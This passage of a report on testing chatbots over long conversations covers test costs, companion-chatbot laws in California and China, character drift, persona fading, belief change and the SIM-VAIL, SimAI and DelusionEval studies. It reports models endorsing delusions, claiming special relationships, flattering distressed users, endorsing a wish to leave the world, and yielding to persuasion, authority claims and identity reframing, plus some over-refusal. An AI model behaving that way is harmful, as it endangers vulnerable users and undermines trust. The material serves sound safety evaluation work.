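Filters help much less with relational harm. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist contrast a reply that leaves a user room to check a belief against reality with a comforting reply that closes off the question. They argue that a chatbot that gives the comforting reply dozens of times can deepen the user's isolation and entrench distorted thinking, although one such reply contains little for a filter to block.

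A filter could read more of the conversation and look for patterns. OpenAI's unconnected classifiers suggest that this is possible, but accuracy is a problem. In the chat-log study, the Gemini model flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read them all rejected 51. A live filter with that error rate would interrupt many people who had done nothing wrong. Moore and colleagues recommend their own tool only for broad statistics or for choosing which messages a person should read.

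### Publishing the tests

A detailed test of psychological pressure could teach people how to apply it. The risk is greatest when the simulated user is a manipulator seeking dangerous information, because a transcript of a successful attempt shows others what worked. The risk is much smaller when the simulated user is lonely or deluded, because a distressed person has no use for such instructions and a manipulator would learn little from a test about distress.

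Testers can reduce the risk by publishing the kinds of pressure, the number of turns, the scoring standard and the failure rates while keeping the conversations themselves private. Moore and colleagues similarly protected their participants' privacy by releasing their definitions and labelling tool but not the full logs. Keeping test conversations private also stops developers from training on them, which would inflate later scores. But outsiders then have to take the results on trust, which is a concern given Adler's warning about what companies choose to publish. Letting independent auditors read the conversations under a confidentiality agreement would solve most of this problem.

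The objection from paternalism, that developers will make their models colder to pass the tests, can only be settled by measuring over-restriction.

### The cost of a hundred turns

Long conversations cost more than their length suggests, because the model rereads the early turns before every reply. Suppose that a user message and its reply together take 300 tokens. At the tenth turn, the model has ten turns' worth of text to process, or 3,000 tokens. Counting the current turn in full to keep the sum simple, a conversation of n turns takes

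300 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 300 × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens.

For ten turns this is 300 × 55, or 16,500 tokens. For a hundred turns it is 300 × 5,050, or 1,515,000 tokens. Ten times as many turns therefore require processing about 92 times as many tokens.

| Turns | Tokens processed | Tokens in the transcript | Time for a person to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 1 minute |
| 10 | 16,500 | 3,000 | 9 minutes |
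| 20 | 63,000 | 6,000 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 382,500 | 15,000 | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 1,515,000 | 30,000 | 90 minutes |

The reading times assume three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute.

The second column assumes no caching. With caching, the system stores and reuses its work on the earlier part of the conversation. A hundred turns would then cost only ten times as much as ten turns if reuse were free, or about 41 times as much if cached text cost a tenth of the normal price. Using a simulated user roughly doubles the figures, because it has to process the conversation as well. Replaying a transcript costs about a fiftieth as much as generating the whole conversation, because the model processes 30,000 tokens once and answers the test message.

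These numbers make long tests look more expensive than they are, because tokens are cheap. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, a thousand hundred-turn conversations would cost about $4,500 without caching. Reading them would take a person 1,500 hours. Even if an automated judge scores every conversation, people have to read a good sample to check the judge, and clinicians may have to write the personas. Staff hours are therefore the better unit for the budget. A hundred-turn test takes ten times as many staff hours as a ten-turn one, which is easier to justify than the increase in tokens.

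The figures in the table also favor tests of moderate length. A twenty-turn conversation takes about a twenty-fourth of the processing and a fifth of the reading time of a hundred-turn one, and would have been long enough to include the first extravagant praise in Brooks's case.

### What the law requires

California and China both regulate companion chatbots. The governor of California approved that state's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), better known as SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Its central duty, set out in *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22602* (2025), is that an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm.

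Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, though the law gives no guidance on these methods, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that they are talking to an AI. The law also requires annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 and lets people injured by a violation sue, according to the legislature's digest in *Companion Chatbots*. An early draft from the legislature also required regular third-party audits.

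None of these provisions requires a multi-turn test. But the duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content applies throughout a conversation, so an operator that has tested only first replies has little reason to trust its protocol. The duty doesn't cover emotional dependence or delusions unconnected with self-harm.

China's rules are more relevant to long conversations. The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies, took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article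 13 requires providers to promptly identify and respond to risks to users. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), also lists safety assessments and measures against addiction among the requirements.

Neither Article 2 nor Article 13 requires a multi-turn test. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong and Wang (2026) propose adding a mechanism for testing risks in advance, which suggests they find the present rules inadequate on this point. A provider that takes Article 13 seriously will still need a way to recognise a risk that builds up over many messages, and a long-conversation test is one way to check that it can.

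### Dividing a test budget

With so little in these provisions about test length, the developer has to decide. A reasonable rule is to estimate, for each type of harm,

priority for long tests = severity × frequency × share of failures that short tests miss,

and to spend staff hours on long tests where this product is highest. Severity means how bad a single failure would be. Frequency means how often users of this particular product get into the situation, so a companion app and a coding assistant built on the same model should divide their budgets differently.

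Suppose that a developer rates bad advice about recreational drugs at 1 for severity and 100 for frequency, and thinks that short tests miss a tenth of the failures. Multiplying the three numbers gives a priority of 10. The developer rates the encouragement of delusions at 5 for severity and 20 for frequency, and thinks that short tests miss six tenths of the failures, which gives a priority of 60. Delusions should therefore get most of the long tests, even though drug questions come up five times as often. These numbers are invented, and real ones will be rough, but writing them down at least helps colleagues and auditors see where they disagree.

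The rule doesn't work for catastrophic harms such as mass-casualty weapons, because it multiplies an enormous severity by an unknown frequency and the result can be almost anything. The developer should first set aside a fixed amount of test effort for these harms and use it for both short and long tests, with the filters on and off.

For everything else, the share of failures that short tests miss is the hardest quantity to estimate because it varies so much between models, so the practical solution is to run a pilot. A pilot with 40 twenty-turn conversations on each of five harms would process about 12.6 million tokens without caching, not counting the simulated user, and one person could read all 200 conversations in about 60 hours. If none of the 40 conversations on a harm goes wrong, a failure rate above about 7% is unlikely for conversations of that kind. Suicide needs a larger pilot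 because a much lower failure rate would still be serious.

The developer should use the pilot's results to allocate the remaining testing hours. If the pilot finds nothing that short tests had missed, the developer can return most of the money to short tests. If it finds new failures for a particular harm, the developer should run more long conversations on that harm. If the failures cluster in the last few turns, some of those conversations should run to fifty or a hundred turns, because the chance of failure at each turn may still be rising at turn twenty. If a model already fails the short test for some harm, the developer should fix that before paying for a long one.

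## Choosing which pressures to test

If a pilot mixes warmth, distress and identity claims in the same conversations, the tester may find that a model fails without learning which pressure caused the failure, and the developer won't know what to fix. Varying the pressures separately would show the cause. Few testers have the resources to vary all of them, so they need some idea of which ones matter and why.

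### The assistant character inside a model

A language model first learns to continue text in the voice of almost anyone. Further training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the internal activity of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment it writes. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If two kinds of text consistently produce points in different regions, the line from one region to the other gives a direction, and any new reply has a position along it.

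Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions under five different instructions. They discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations for each character. They did the same for the model answering as its ordinary self. The direction they call the Assistant Axis is

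v = average for the ordinary assistant − average over the characters the model fully played.

A reply with a high position on this axis resembles the usual assistant, and one with a low position resembles somebody else.

To test whether the direction contributes to a change of character or only accompanies it, the researchers added or subtracted multiples of v while the models were writing. This changed the models' behaviour, so the direction has some control over it. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model. After the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt had assigned them a harmful character.

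### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had simulated users talk to the models for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed in the assistant's usual range when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted well out of it when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware. All three tested models showed this pattern, with three different models playing the user, although nobody had told them to change character.

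The individual messages that moved the models furthest out of character included confessions of vulnerability and demands that the model describe its inner experience. Some told the model that its caution was only a performance, which is close to identity reframing. Requests for creative writing in a particular voice also had this effect, though they are usually harmless. Practical how-to questions and requests to edit a text kept the models in character.

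The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position on the axis. If that's right, a short test could reproduce much of the drift by opening with the kind of message that usually comes late in a conversation.

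This result calls for caution for two reasons. The analysis did not use the model's earlier position as a predictor, so the earlier conversation may still have a smaller effect. Also, people rarely tell a chatbot in their first message that nobody else understands them, so the latest message partly reflects the conversation before it. A tester can separate the effect of the message from that of the earlier conversation by sending the same message at turn 1 and at turn 15.

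### From drift to harmful replies

A model can leave its usual character without becoming dangerous. To measure how closely the two are linked, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to create 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, asked one at a time. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

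Squaring those correlations shows that position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Much of the rest depends on which character has replaced the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Replies near the assistant end were rarely followed by harm, so the axis is better at identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones.

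This experiment also used assigned roles, so it doesn't establish that a model which drifts because a user is upset becomes equally willing to answer harmful questions. The paper's only evidence for that is individual conversations. In one, Llama gradually claimed a special relationship with a distressed simulated user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

### Limiting the movement

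If leaving the assistant's range contributes to harm, keeping a model inside the range should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations, τ is the minimum, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on the axis, assuming v has length 1. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 6, the second factor is −4, so the formula adds 4 in the direction of v and raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the second factor is zero and h doesn't change.

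The researchers set the minimum near the ordinary assistant's average position and applied it in several layers of Qwen and Llama. On 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful character, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. The models did no worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

These results probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same tests. The 60% also comes from prompts that explicitly assign the model a character. The evidence for long conversations is a handful of replays. In one, a user became convinced that he was uncovering a theory of AI consciousness, and without capping, Qwen called him "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same user messages with capping on, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. A real user would have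 reacted to the changed replies, so the rest of the conversation might have gone differently.

The four ability tests also don't measure whether capping makes fiction and role-play duller. It might, since requests for a distinctive literary voice move models away from the assistant end. All three models are smaller than the leading commercial ones and ran without a separate reasoning step.

The study is useful to testers mainly because it gives them a reason to include distress and identity reframing in long tests. It also supports testing the two separately, since a model might handle one well and the other badly.

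### What a hundred turns do to an assigned character

The assistant character may be loosely defined because of how developers create it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that training leaves the assistant as an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its training data. On this view, a user who says the assistant is a mask is offering the model a more detailed character to play. This is a plausible explanation of identity reframing, but it is still only an argument.

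A character that a user or operator assigns is even less stable. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and a murderous spaceship computer, in dialogues of more than 100 turns. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for ordinary things, such as recipes and travel plans, in others. The researchers then replayed each dialogue up to ten different points and asked test questions after each. Some questions were dangerous, and others only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

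The characters faded, especially when the user was asking for practical help, and the replies became more like those of the same model with no character. At the start, the models in character answered more of the dangerous questions than the ordinary assistants did. As the dialogues continued, they refused more of these questions, and their refusal rate approached that of the ordinary assistants. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless questions, so part of the safety gain there was over-restriction.

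Longer conversations therefore made these models safer, whereas the small models described earlier, which faced one persistent harmful request, became less safe. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the instruction that assigned the character, so the models return to their trained behavior. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a similar explanation, that models follow an instruction less reliably as competing text accumulates. It adds that longer conversations can make models more inclined to agree with the user.

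This dilution improves safety when the instruction tells the model to play a villain. But many operators also put safeguards in the system prompt, such as telling a companion chatbot not to act as a romantic partner, and these may fade too. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models told to be cold became warmer and more human-like over 100 turns. An operator who relies on a reserved tone to discourage attachment should test whether that tone lasts through long conversations.

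These models returned to their default character while Lu and colleagues' models left it, probably because the conversations differed in content. Requests for recipes and travel plans tend to keep a model in its assistant role, while confessions and talk of machine consciousness tend to draw it out. Ordinary requests also had this effect in one of Lu and colleagues' own conversations, where a prompt had made Qwen play a dealer in illegal information. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen moved back into the assistant's range and refused the next harmful question in about half of the attempts. It had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

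### Opinions that change with debate and reading

Conversation can also change a model's positions while its character stays the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after they discussed a topic, read texts or did research. In the discussions, another model argued the opposite side for ten rounds of roughly one turn each, and the questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the other two settings, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or searched the web themselves, and the questions concerned political issues such as gun control.

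The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

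Deliberate argument seems to have a much larger effect than reading, but the two halves of the table use different questions. For the discussions, Geng and colleagues also chose risky requests on which models already disagreed, and those answers may be easier to change. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the high figures for GPT-5, since only 1.7% of its political answers changed after research.

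A change of position did not always make the other model less safe. Claude often refused the risky requests and argued that they were harmful, which could lead the other model to refuse too. A tester who copies this design should record the direction of each change, because an overall figure like 54.7% combines improvements with failures.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After debate, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6% of cases. Stated positions shifted in the first few rounds and then settled, while actions kept changing up to the tenth round. A short test may therefore be enough to show whether a model can be talked out of an opinion, but testing an AI agent's actions takes more turns.

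Geng and colleagues tested whether particular facts were responsible by removing up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question from the reading material. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions on a smaller set of questions before the cuts, and between 83% and 90% after them. The overall slant of a long text may therefore matter more than any one statement in it. However, the test covered only ten questions and two models, and relevant material could easily have remained.

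### Drift in harmless conversations

Drift does occur in harmless conversations. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found it in conversations about recipes and travel plans, and Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found it in programming work. They collected 57 real sessions with AI coding tools, copied the conversation at various points, and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a coding session.

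Ding and colleagues compared each real session with meaningless filler text of the same length and structure, so any difference must come from the content. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant style. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the matching filler.

In the larger set of sessions, the change had already appeared by the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. Scrambled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the models were responding more to real work in general than to any particular history. In September 2026, the team added newer models and found wide differences. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was somewhere in between.

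The size of the effect is uncertain. Five judge models scored replies from the larger set and disagreed even about whether the average model had moved away from the usual style, though they agreed on which models drifted more. The models in the main comparison were also all reading a session that Claude had written, so it is unclear how much they would drift in sessions they wrote themselves.

Stating a preference for Python harms nobody. Ding and colleagues found two practical problems: longer replies and, in some models, failure to follow a required output format. A test that counts any departure from the opening style as a safety failure would therefore fail models for ordinary adaptation to their users. Testers need a *matched benign conversation*, a harmless one of the same length and tone, to measure how much a model drifts without pressure. They also need to score harmful conduct separately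 from style.

### Social influence in short exchanges

Claimed authority and flattery are easier to isolate because they fit into one message. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that classic persuasion techniques raised compliance across three reasoning models from 35.3% to 51.3% for requests that models should refuse.

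The experiment tested each technique separately by comparing persuasive messages with controls of similar length and tone that left the technique out. Authority and liking, which includes praise for the model, each increased compliance on its own, though liking was among the weakest of the seven techniques. The researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking because the effects depended heavily on the wording.

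*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the team's earlier study of one older model, found a larger effect, but it used a milder request, so the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. Their best guess is that models learn from the many examples in human writing of people deferring to experts and helping those they like. Training on human ratings may then reinforce these patterns by rewarding cooperative replies.

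These exchanges lasted only one or two turns, so we can't tell from them whether flattery becomes more effective or wears off over fifty turns. The models' reasoning sometimes described the user as trying to charm them, and a longer campaign would give them more chances to detect this.

The ranking of techniques also varies between models. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, endorsements from high-status people changed 64.4% of GPT-5's stated positions, more than open debate did. The same technique changed 15.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's positions, far fewer than debate did. A tester therefore can't assume that the most effective technique on one model will be the most effective on another.

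### Testing pressures alone and together

Even good tests of individual pressures can miss a failure that needs two of them together. Suppose a tester has 200 conversations to study warmth and identity reframing. The tester could use neither pressure in fifty, only warmth in fifty, only identity reframing in fifty, and both in fifty. If the failures number 1, 2, 3 and 15 respectively, each pressure has little effect alone, but the combination is dangerous.

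*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how models respond to users who treat them as friends or partners, crosses conditions in a similar way. It combines four types of user with five courses the conversation can take. Running each combination five times on each of eight models produces 800 transcripts. Crossing all six pressures in the table below would take 64 combinations, which is too many for most pilots.

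In long conversations, testers could reasonably start with distress and identity reframing, first separately and then together, and add warmth if the budget allows. Flattery and claimed authority can start in short tests, because the evidence for them comes from such tests and each trial takes few resources. Persistence needs its own long conversations in a neutral tone, because otherwise the tester can't separate its effect from those of the emotional pressures.

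In the table, "moderate" means controlled experiments found an effect in several models, but not in long conversations with real users. "Weak" means the evidence comes mainly from individual cases or from conversations that mixed several pressures.

| Pressure | Proposed mechanism | Strength of evidence | Isolated from the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The model continues in line with its own earlier answers, and accumulating text dilutes its instructions | Moderate; large declines in safety, but in three small models | Partly; free of emotional pressure, but not separated from length |
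| Warmth | Training rewards agreeable replies, and the model matches the closeness already in the conversation | Weak; mainly chat logs and case studies | No; it usually comes with distress or flattery |
| Distress | Emotional disclosure draws the model away from its assistant character | Moderate for drift; weak for resulting harm | Partly; the user did not ask for a new character, but the conversations also involved closeness |
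| Flattery | The model reproduces the human habit of helping people who praise | Moderate; a small effect | Yes, in short exchanges only |
| Claimed authority | The model reproduces human deference to experts and officials | Moderate; the effect varies with wording and model | Yes, in short exchanges only |
| Identity reframing | The assistant character is loosely fixed, so another can replace it | Moderate for assigned roles; weak for claims about a hidden true self | Partly; researchers have tested roles without rapport, but claims about a true self came mixed with talk of AI consciousness |

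## Building the test conversations

Every test conversation needs a user's messages and a chatbot's earlier replies, and the methods for building one differ mainly in where these come from.

With a *fixed script*, a person writes all the user's messages in advance and the tested model answers them in order, as with Jamil and Schmitt's three messages about medication. A simulated user, or a person playing the user, can respond to what the model has just said. With a replayed transcript, the tested model writes only the reply that the judge scores. A tester can hold the conversation through the model's API, the connection that developers provide for other programs, or in the live product, which has its own filters, memory and system prompt.

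| Method | Realism | Control | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Low after a few turns | High | Very low | The user's next message ignores what the model just said |
| Simulated user | Moderate | Moderate | Low per conversation, plus staff time for personas and checking | The user pushes too hard and never leaves |
| Human role-play | Fairly high | Low | High | Testers fall back on the same few tactics |
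| Replayed transcript | High if the user was real | Very high | Low per model, after expensive preparation | A better reply has no effect on what follows |
| Live product | Highest | Low | High if people paste the messages by hand | The product changes and nobody can repeat the test |

The methods can be combined. For example, Nicholls and colleagues replayed a conversation that one of them had role-played. A fixed script works for three turns, but by turn 20 the user's messages may no longer fit the model's replies, such as when the user thanks the model for a promise it never made. Most long tests therefore use simulated users or replays.

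### Thirty simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test of nine models with simulated users. The test first appeared in a February 2026 preprint, the one that described the loop between a chatbot and a man who thinks his neighbours are watching him. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in August.

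They chose simulation because fixed messages become less informative as developers tune their models on them, and human red-teamers are expensive and may settle on tactics that ordinary users don't use.

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. Each also wanted the chatbot to do one of six things: confirm a belief, permit something risky, offer reassurance that helped them avoid a problem, become close to them, agree that their symptoms were harmless, or admire an extreme state of mind. Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each of the nine models three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The instructions prohibited direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so such requests don't explain the failures.

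The conversations ran on Petri, an open-source program for automated red-teaming. In Petri, one model, called the auditor, plays the user according to a written brief. In SIM-VAIL the auditor was usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a separate judge model scored the results.

Unlike a real user, a Petri auditor can also write the beginning of the tested model's reply, make up the output of software tools, or rewind the conversation and try a different message. These abilities help testers find failures but make the failures harder to count. If an auditor rewinds four times before it gets a bad reply, the final conversation could look like one attempt and one failure. A tester who wants a failure rate should switch rewinding off or count every attempt.

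The auditor's instructions also affect how the results should be read. SIM-VAIL's auditor had to stay in character while trying to provoke a safety failure. In its announcement of the study, the University of Oxford warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

### Why the scores rose

SIM-VAIL conversations ran for at most ten turns and stopped earlier if the auditor judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns. The judge rated the chatbot's behaviour at each turn from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Ratings rose as conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis, and early and sharply when the user wanted closeness or admiration.

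The judge saw each exchange separately, so reading more of the conversation can't have made it stricter. But the user's messages may have changed, since an auditor trying to provoke a failure will probably push harder over time. The chatbot may simply have responded to harder messages.

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two experiments on 482 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7. In one, they had a model rewrite the user's preceding message to be calmer, then generated the chatbot's reply to both versions. In the other, they replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue.

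Both changes made the chatbot's next reply safer. To compare the sizes of the effects, we can divide each reported t statistic by the square root of the number of conversations, which gives the average change in standard deviations:

calmer user message: 38.29 / √482 ≈ 1.7

safer chatbot reply: 9.33 / √482 ≈ 0.4.

By this measure, the user's latest message had about four times as much influence as the chatbot's own previous reply. Lu and colleagues also found that the latest message predicted the model's next reply well. Much of the rise in SIM-VAIL could therefore come from the auditor's escalating messages. The earlier conversation still had some effect of its own, because one safer reply lowered later ratings by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and the difference lasted for all five turns the researchers followed.

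They also simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things. The chatbots behaved significantly better with them, so the user's vulnerability does affect the result. But the healthy users were still asking for things like permission to do something risky, so this control isn't quite a matched benign conversation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. Since Claude models had also played the user and judged the replies, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its rating worsened to 1.9. They concluded that favouritism doesn't explain Claude's lead, which is probably right, but the 1.9 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 3.02 because different models played the user and judged the replies. A tester comparing models from different companies should run all of them with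 at least two different models playing the user.

### Whether reducing one risk increases another

The preprint said SIM-VAIL had revealed trade-offs in which reducing one type of harm could make another worse. The published version says only that safety improvements "may involve trade-offs", a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

The evidence against a trade-off comes from principal component analysis, a method for finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Weilnhammer and colleagues applied it to 13 scores for each conversation, including flattery, dependence and help with risky actions. A single component accounted for 62.4% of the variation. It ranged from conversations with good therapeutic quality to conversations in which the chatbot reinforced beliefs, flattered the user and helped with risky plans. A chatbot that did badly in one of these ways therefore usually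 did badly in the others.

The next component accounted for another 8.51%. It separated relational harms, such as dependence, from stigma and harm to other people. Two chatbots with the same overall score can therefore fail in different ways. Conversations with depressed users tended towards relational harm, while those with manic users tended towards stigma and harm to others.

None of this shows what happens when a developer fixes one of the problems. The researchers suggest that making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce overt harm while encouraging dependence. That is plausible, but to test it, someone would have to train a model to be more empathetic and measure both harms before and after. Until then, a tester should include at least one relational harm and one overt harm in every set of conversations.

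### Making simulated users more realistic

Twenty-seven doctors rated the realism of SIM-VAIL's simulated users. They gave an average of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% of the messages clearly artificial. But they saw one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a whole conversation developed the way a real one would.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), a simulated user wrote messages that were plausible individually but didn't add up to a realistic conversation. After ChatGPT repeatedly urged the user to seek help, the user said they were calling a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, and later that they were at the hospital, but kept chatting throughout. A real person would probably have stopped typing, but the simulation had no way to show that ChatGPT's advice had worked.

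In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) try to make the user's behaviour more consistent by modelling the psychology behind it. Their system takes a short profile, for example of an anxious and isolated patient, and turns it into a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events. Arrows show which ones cause or reinforce others. For instance, anxiety may stop the patient from talking about a problem, which increases the isolation and then the anxiety.

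One model, the Observer, builds this network, and another, the Actor, uses it to speak as the patient. Between 1% and 16% of the links start out hidden, to represent things that patients don't yet recognise or want to mention, and the conversation can bring them out. To train the Actor, the researchers had it talk to a simulated therapist, then had the Observer reconstruct the network from the conversation alone. The Actor scored higher the closer the reconstruction was to the original. The networks came from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 helped expand into 3,096 profiles.

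Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients, and rated SimAI's as more authentic on average than those of the competing systems. SimAI's patients also varied much more between runs. Li and colleagues measured this by listing the details that each run expressed and calculating

1 − (details that appear in both runs / details that appear in either run).

SimAI scored 0.973, so two runs of the same profile shared only around 3% of their details. It scored 0.941 out of 1 for staying faithful to the profile, slightly below two of its competitors.

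This much variety helps testers find unexpected failures but makes controlled experiments harder. If two simulations of one patient have so little in common, a tester needs many conversations to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the simulated patients. The interviews also followed a therapist's list of topics. People talk to chatbots differently, so testers should compare SimAI's conversations with real chat logs before using it.

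### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead uses chat logs from 18 real users. The logs come from the same collection as the study of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and several of the researchers worked on both projects.

The team cut the logs into passages of up to 20 messages, or about ten turns, and looked for those in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be conscious or discouraging self-harm. Eight members checked the candidates by hand and kept 589 different conversation histories.

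The researchers stop at every user message in a passage and have the new model reply. A judge model scores the reply. The researchers then discard it, restore what the original chatbot wrote, and move on to the next user message. The table shows how often selected models displayed three of the behaviours, as a percentage of the replies in the passages chosen for each behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
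|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Larger models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, expressed romantic interest about a third as often as Opus 4.7 and discouraged self-harm slightly more often. Qwen3.5-9B, an even smaller model, rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. A test that counted only bad behaviour would have made Qwen look like one of the safest models.

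The scores are useful for comparing new models with each other, but they don't show how much chatbots have improved since the original conversations. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers tested it again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. They expected an improvement because they had picked passages in which the original replies were bad, and a second attempt at anything chosen for being bad will usually look better.

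### Adding 350 earlier messages

Moore and colleagues also included more of the original conversation before each passage. With 350 extra messages, or about 175 turns, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They report context effects for GPT-5.4, whose rate in the main test was also 30.0%.

A reply counts as a failure here if it didn't discourage self-harm. GPT-5.4 never encouraged self-harm in the main test. The judge also scored the reply to every user message in a passage, including messages that may not have been about self-harm, so some of these failures may have been reasonable replies.

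The size of the rise is uncertain, partly because the self-harm passages came from only six people. The researchers also left many passages out of the longer test because fewer than 350 messages came before them, so the 30.0% and the 41.1% come from partly different sets of conversations.

Other results do point in the same direction. Longer histories contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, so the researchers estimated the effect of length after controlling for how often the behaviour had already appeared. For each additional 100 messages, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and relational behaviour, such as claims of affection, rose by about 6. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points. Flattery and encouragement of harm did not clearly change.

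This seems to conflict with the study in which GPT-5.2 Instant became safer after reading 50 turns of Lee's delusions. The reason may be that the models are different, or that the conversations started at different points. Lee's first message had no history, whereas most DelusionEval replies came after some conversation. A model might become more careful once it has enough context to detect that a person is unwell, then gradually less careful as the conversation goes on. Testing the same model after 0, 10, 50 and 200 turns would show whether this happens.

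### What a replay leaves out

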